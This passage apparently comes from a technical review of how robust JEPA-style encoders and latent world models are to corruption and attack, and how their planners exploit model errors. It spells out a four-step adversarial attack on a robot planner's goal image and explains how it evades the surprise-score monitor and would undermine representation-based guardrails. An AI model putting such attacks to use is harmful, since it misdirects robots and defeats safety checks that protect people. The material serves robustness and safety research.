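The models differed more clearly when patches of the video were blanked out. With half of the patches missing, V-JEPA 2.1 still classified 61.1% of the clips correctly and VideoMAEv2 only 8.8%. Both had trained on videos with hidden patches, so practice with missing patches doesn't explain the difference. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute it to predicting representations instead of pixels. However, V-JEPA 1 also predicts representations, and it kept only 57% of its accuracy on average across three levels of patch removal, compared with 54% for VideoMAEv2 and 86% for V-JEPA 2.1. Much of V-JEPA 2.1's advantage must therefore come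 from other improvements, such as more training data.

A model's accuracy can also drop sharply when its representations barely change. With half of the patches missing, VideoPrism's accuracy fell to 4.2%, even though its representations still had a cosine similarity of 0.976 to those of the intact clips (1 means the same direction). A developer therefore can't conclude that an input is harmless just because it hardly changes the representation.

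The strongest evidence for latent prediction comes from planning experiments. Alrasheed and colleagues trained the same small predictor on top of each encoder and used it to plan a simulated robot arm's movements, guided by images from an expert's demonstration. With clear images, the arm opened a drawer or closed a door in 98% of attempts with V-JEPA 2.1 and 97% with V-JEPA 2, compared with 35% for VideoMAEv2 and 32% for VideoPrism. Under heavy noise, snow or missing patches, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts, V-JEPA 2 in 40, VideoPrism in 12 and VideoMAEv2 in one. On opening a window, a task not included in the predictors' training, the two V-JEPA models succeeded in 35 and 34 of 40 attempts, VideoPrism in five and VideoMAEv2 in none.

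To check whether the predictions mattered, the researchers repeated some tests with an untrained predictor. In the snow, V-JEPA 2.1 closed the door in 28 of 30 attempts with the trained predictor and in none with the untrained one. With clear images, V-JEPA 2 closed the door about as often with either predictor, so this easy version of the task is a poor test of the world model.

The encoders still differed in training data, image resolution and clip length, so Alrasheed and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a benefit from latent prediction, not as proof of one. Data quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because V-JEPA 1 trained on about 2 million clips and did better than VideoPrism, which trained on at least 36 million.

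### Comparisons with photographs and supervised models

Van Assel and colleagues tested models on corrupted photographs. These models started out closer in accuracy, and the two joint-embedding methods still lost less than half as much accuracy as the reconstruction method. Neither joint-embedding method is a JEPA, however, and DINO, one of the two, usually has blurred and recoloured pictures in its training data, which may explain some of its advantage.

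The evidence is mixed on whether latent predictive models are more robust than supervised ones, which learn from labelled examples. In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 with a small trained classifier withstood corruption and missing patches better than TimeSformer, a supervised video model trained on the same task, though the two models differ in design as well as training. Van Assel and colleagues found the opposite with small photographs, where simulated fog damaged the representations from VICReg, a joint-embedding method, much more than those from supervised training. Adding light fog to VICReg's training pictures helped, but a developer would have to anticipate fog to add it.

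In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026), Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko compared a JEPA with models that reconstruct their input, using a toy problem with known hidden variables. The JEPA was much more robust to noise at first, but they traced much of the difference to factors other than reconstruction, including how each model selected what to keep. A reconstruction model that learned to select the predictable parts of its input then matched or beat the JEPA. If this holds for real images, developers could get the benefit LeCun wants without giving up reconstruction.

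### Chest X-rays

*Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, November 2026) tested four JEPA encoders on chest X-rays. Three had been trained on medical images and the fourth, I-JEPA, on ordinary photographs. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a small network on top, which they call a predictor, together with a classifier for 14 diseases.

The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random image with a disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The tests included changes in brightness, contrast and noise, as well as two attacks that query the model without using its gradient. The worst result was for I-JEPA, whose AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.53 under one of the attacks. The AUROC of the three medical encoders barely changed under the attacks or the noise but fell by up to 0.11 when the brightness or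 contrast changed. The tests covered only JEPAs, so these figures don't show whether JEPAs are more fragile than other kinds of encoder.

Mansur and colleagues then retrained the small predictor and classifier on clean and altered images together. They included the strongest version of each alteration and rewarded the predictor for giving an image and its altered copy similar representations. The average score on the most heavily altered test images rose from 0.58 to 0.68 for I-JEPA and from 0.54 to 0.62 for CheXWorld, one of the medical encoders. The other two gained about 0.02. When they repeated the retraining from other random starting points, CheXWorld averaged only 0.58.

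The researchers tested the retrained models on the same five kinds of alteration used in training, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to other kinds. Some of the recovery may not reflect robustness, because the original predictor was evidently poor and further training could have improved it even without altered images. It scored 0.65 on clean images, while a plain linear classifier on top of I-JEPA scored 0.75.

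Mansur and colleagues also tested a predictor designed to be robust without training on altered images. It replaced each local feature with the nearest of 128 stored patterns, which should erase small changes. Trained only on clean images, it lost more of its accuracy on altered images than the ordinary predictor did, for all four encoders. Training on the alterations worked better in this experiment.

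### An altered picture of the goal

LeWorldModel, the small JEPA that Maes and colleagues trained on simulated robots, plans by comparing its predictions with a picture of the goal. In another study from November 2026, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, attacked that picture. In their main task, Push-T, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The attacker knows the encoder's weights and proceeds as follows:

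1. Render a false goal, the same scene with the block moved by 17 pixels.
2. Encode this picture to get the target representation.
3. Use projected gradient descent to alter the true goal picture, changing each colour value by at most 4/255, until its representation is as close as possible to the target.
4. Give the altered picture to the planner, which otherwise runs as usual.

Step 3 takes about half a second. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the planner now pushes the block towards the false goal. The table shows how often the planner reached the true goal in Push-T and three other tasks.

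| Task | No attack | Random noise, 8/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Undisguised picture of the false goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87% | 88% | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Two-Room, moving through a door | 86% | 87% | 38% | 30% | 38% |
| Reacher, moving a two-jointed arm | 61% | 60% | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| Cube, moving a cube with a robot arm | 70% | 71% | 54% | 53% | 56% |

The attack did almost as much damage as an undisguised picture of the false goal. Random noise of twice the size was harmless because its effects mostly cancel, as in the two-cloud problem. The attack did less damage on Cube because the cube started close enough to its goal in 73% of attempts.

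Altering the camera images worked about as well as altering the goal, reducing success on Push-T to 35% at 4/255. Bhosikar and colleagues also trained a separate network to estimate the block's position from the representation of an image. At 4/255, it placed the block nearer to the false position than the true one in 73% of scenes, while its estimate of the agent's position moved by only about 6 pixels. So the attacker can falsify one fact about the scene and leave the rest roughly correct.

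The Gaussian regulariser, SIGReg, gave no protection because it doesn't limit how far a small change to one picture can move its representation. The attacker also moves the representation toward that of an ordinary scene, so the result doesn't look unusual. Running SIGReg's statistical test on the representations during planning didn't help either, since it raised false alarms on 49% to 100% of unaltered sequences with little movement.

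LeWorldModel also has a surprise score, which measures how far the representation of each new camera image is from the one the model predicted. It caught every attack on a single camera image. But when the attacker altered every image consistently, the false scene changed roughly as the model predicted, and the score caught only 44% to 59% of the attacks at a setting that flagged 5% of normal sequences. The score can't detect an altered goal picture, because the model never predicts what the goal will look like.

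An accident in the Reacher experiments shows that even unaltered representations can depend on irrelevant details. When the researchers rendered the scenes themselves, the floor's checkerboard pattern was slightly shifted from the training data. This shift changed the representation more than moving the arm by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) did. Using these images as goals reduced success from 56% to between 27% and 30%, even though they showed the arm in the correct position. A JEPA can learn to ignore moving leaves because they are unpredictable, but training on a floor that always looks the same does not teach the encoder to ignore it.

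Bhosikar and colleagues didn't run the attack on a planner with another kind of encoder, so their results don't show that JEPAs are unusually vulnerable. They suggest adversarial training of the encoder as a defence, but they didn't test any defences. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the World Lies* that an attacker who supplies the world model can corrupt it so that it passes the usual checks on clean data but misdirects a planner when a visual trigger appears.

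### When a longer search gives a worse plan

A planner can also fail without an attacker. It searches for actions with a low predicted cost, and some have a low predicted cost only because the world model is wrong about them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares such plans to adversarial images. Just as a search can turn static into an image that CLIP confidently classifies as a cat, it can produce a plan that reaches the goal only in the world model's predictions.

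They studied the latent world models LeWorldModel, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. DINO-WM predicts future representations from a fixed encoder trained on photographs. In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door into the next room. The standard planner is the cross-entropy method, the same search that LeWorldModel uses. It normally runs for 30 rounds of 300 action sequences, basing each new round on the best 30 sequences from the one before.

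Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator after every round of this search. With DINO-WM on Wall, the share of successful plans peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At the end of the normal search, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some earlier round.

A simple model explains why the plans get worse. Suppose a plan's predicted cost is its true cost plus an error that doesn't depend on it. If the true costs of the candidate plans have variance V_true and the errors have variance V_error, the share of a difference in predicted cost that is real is, on average,

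$$\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}}.$$

At first the candidates differ greatly in quality, so choosing the lowest predicted cost mostly picks good plans. As the search narrows, the true costs become more alike, and the remaining differences in predicted cost are mostly errors. On Wall, the measured share was 85% after 10 rounds and 44% after 20. In this simple model, the variance of the true costs therefore fell from almost six times the error variance to below it.

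The world model's predictions are a poor guide to which plans will fail. Tian and colleagues tried to separate failing plans from successful ones using the predicted cost, the distance of the predicted outcome from the training data and several other measures, but none had an AUROC above 0.63. The search has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes resemble real ones, so measures based on the same predictions can do little to distinguish the failures. Restricting actions to the range seen in training reduced the share of solved problems that were lost on Wall from 52% to 37%. It had no effect on Cube, where most of the harmful plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted.

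### Checking a plan against its own predictions

Tian and colleagues repaired the planner without retraining the world model. They trained a small network g to infer the actions that led from one representation of a real scene to the next. During planning, g infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if these differ from the planned actions.

The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same place. Three steps right and two left, for example, have the same effect in any order. The network therefore recovers only the sum of the actions. If s(a_t) is that sum for the t-th group of five and ẑ_t is the predicted state before it, the cost of a plan with H groups becomes

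$$\text{predicted cost}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|\,g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\,\big\|^2 ,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a plan's five actions add up to 10 steps right, but the predicted states are only as far apart as real scenes separated by 6 steps. The network then reads back 6, and the penalty for that group is 16λ/H.

Researchers call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions. It added at most 3.1% to planning time in the two cases measured. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% or more of the problems they had solved. The table shows those seven, followed by two of the other six. MPPI is another common planner that generates and compares many action sequences.

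| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost by the end | Success without the check | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
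| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped all seven planners that lost many problems but made some of the others worse, so developers need to measure the losses before using it. It may also work less well in longer searches. When the researchers doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, possibly because the planner had started to find wrong plans that satisfied the check.

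Faulty data caused most of the trouble with DINO-WM on Wall. In the released training data, each unit of action moved the agent two units in the pictures but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both, and it predicted that an action would change the agent's position by half the true amount. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After the model was fine-tuned on corrected positions, the planner lost only 5% of the problems it had solved, and its success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

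The 52% loss on Wall is therefore not typical of latent prediction. But the planners also lost solved problems on Reacher and Cube, which don't use that data. The model's prediction error on its validation data also looked normal, so the usual test didn't reveal the fault. The planner exposed it because searching for low predicted costs favours plans whose predicted costs are too low because of such errors.

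Frequent replanning hides much of the problem. In the standard test on Wall, each search stops after 10 rounds, and the agent plans again after carrying out its first plan. Success after the second plan was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, replanning was less effective, and the check raised success from 70% to 81%.

### Training a world model on its worst errors

A developer can also try to make the world model more reliable instead of checking plans. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, tests two ways of fine-tuning DINO-WM. Both are meant to help a planner that improves its actions by following the gradient of the predicted cost. Such a planner needs much less computation than the cross-entropy method but readily exploits the model's errors.

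One way was to collect the plans this planner produced, run them in a simulator and train the model on what really happened. The other was adversarial training in latent space. For each recorded step, the method finds small changes to the current representation z_t and the action a_t that make the prediction as wrong as possible. It then trains the predictor to give the right next representation anyway:

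$$\min_w\ \operatorname{average}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|\,\mathrm{pred}_w(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\,\big\|^2\Big].$$

This applies the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues to a world model, with a limit on the size of each change. The table shows success rates over 50 trials for each task.

| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's own plans | Trained on adversarial changes | Original model, cross-entropy planner |
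|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adding data from the situations the planner reached made no difference on two of the three tasks, whereas adversarial training helped on all four. Agrawal and colleagues explain that adversarial training smooths the predicted cost, so the gradient leads to good plans more reliably. Adding the planner's own plans to the data hardly changed the shape of the cost. Adversarial training also raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall. However, adversarial perturbations that were too large made the planner worse, and latent adversarial training of language models has the same problem.

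These results don't measure resistance to an attacker. The training changed only the predictor, not the encoder, so it would not correct encoding errors caused by an altered image. The researchers also found that the cross-entropy method hardly exploited the model's errors, but they measured this on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found no losses either. On Wall and Reacher, the same method lost about half of the problems it had solved.

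### What this means for guardrails

None of these experiments included a guardrail cost, LeCun's penalty for dangerous predicted states, so they bear on guardrails only indirectly.

An attacker who can change the representation could probably get past a guardrail that depends on it. Bhosikar and colleagues made the encoder give a false position for the block in Push-T, and a guardrail meant to keep the block away from something would have used that position. A safety margin might help, but it would have to be large. With changes of 8/255 and a false position 35 pixels away, the decoded position was closer to the false position than the true one in 90% of scenes, so in those scenes it was off by at least 17 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A guardrail can avoid this problem for the robot's current state by using direct measurements, such as joint angles, but it still needs the world model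 to predict future states.

A longer search could also give the planner more chances to find an unsafe plan that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. The search may favor these errors less strongly than errors in the goal cost, because a safety error helps a plan get chosen only if that plan also does better on the task. Frequent replanning would be less useful here, because an agent can try again after missing its goal but can't undo a collision.

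The round-trip check would catch some of these plans, but it can't detect a pedestrian missing from the representation because it only tests whether the planned actions match the predicted movement.

The same simulated tasks could provide a direct test. Researchers could add a forbidden area to Wall or Push-T, give the planner a guardrail that penalizes entering it, and count how often plans the model predicts are safe still enter it in the simulator. They could vary the length of the search and repeat the test with altered camera images. They could also compare a guardrail based on representations with one that uses the simulator's true positions at every predicted step, which would show how many violations come from the latent model.

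The existing evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters, and most of the planning experiments involve moving one object in a simulator. Larger encoders trained on more varied video might make fewer errors, as V-JEPA 2.1 did when patches were missing. The comparison with other approaches is also incomplete. Alrasheed and colleagues compared several kinds of encoder without an attacker, and Bhosikar and colleagues tested an attacker on only one kind. Running the goal-image attack on V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2 with the same planner would show whether latent prediction offers any protection against deliberate changes.
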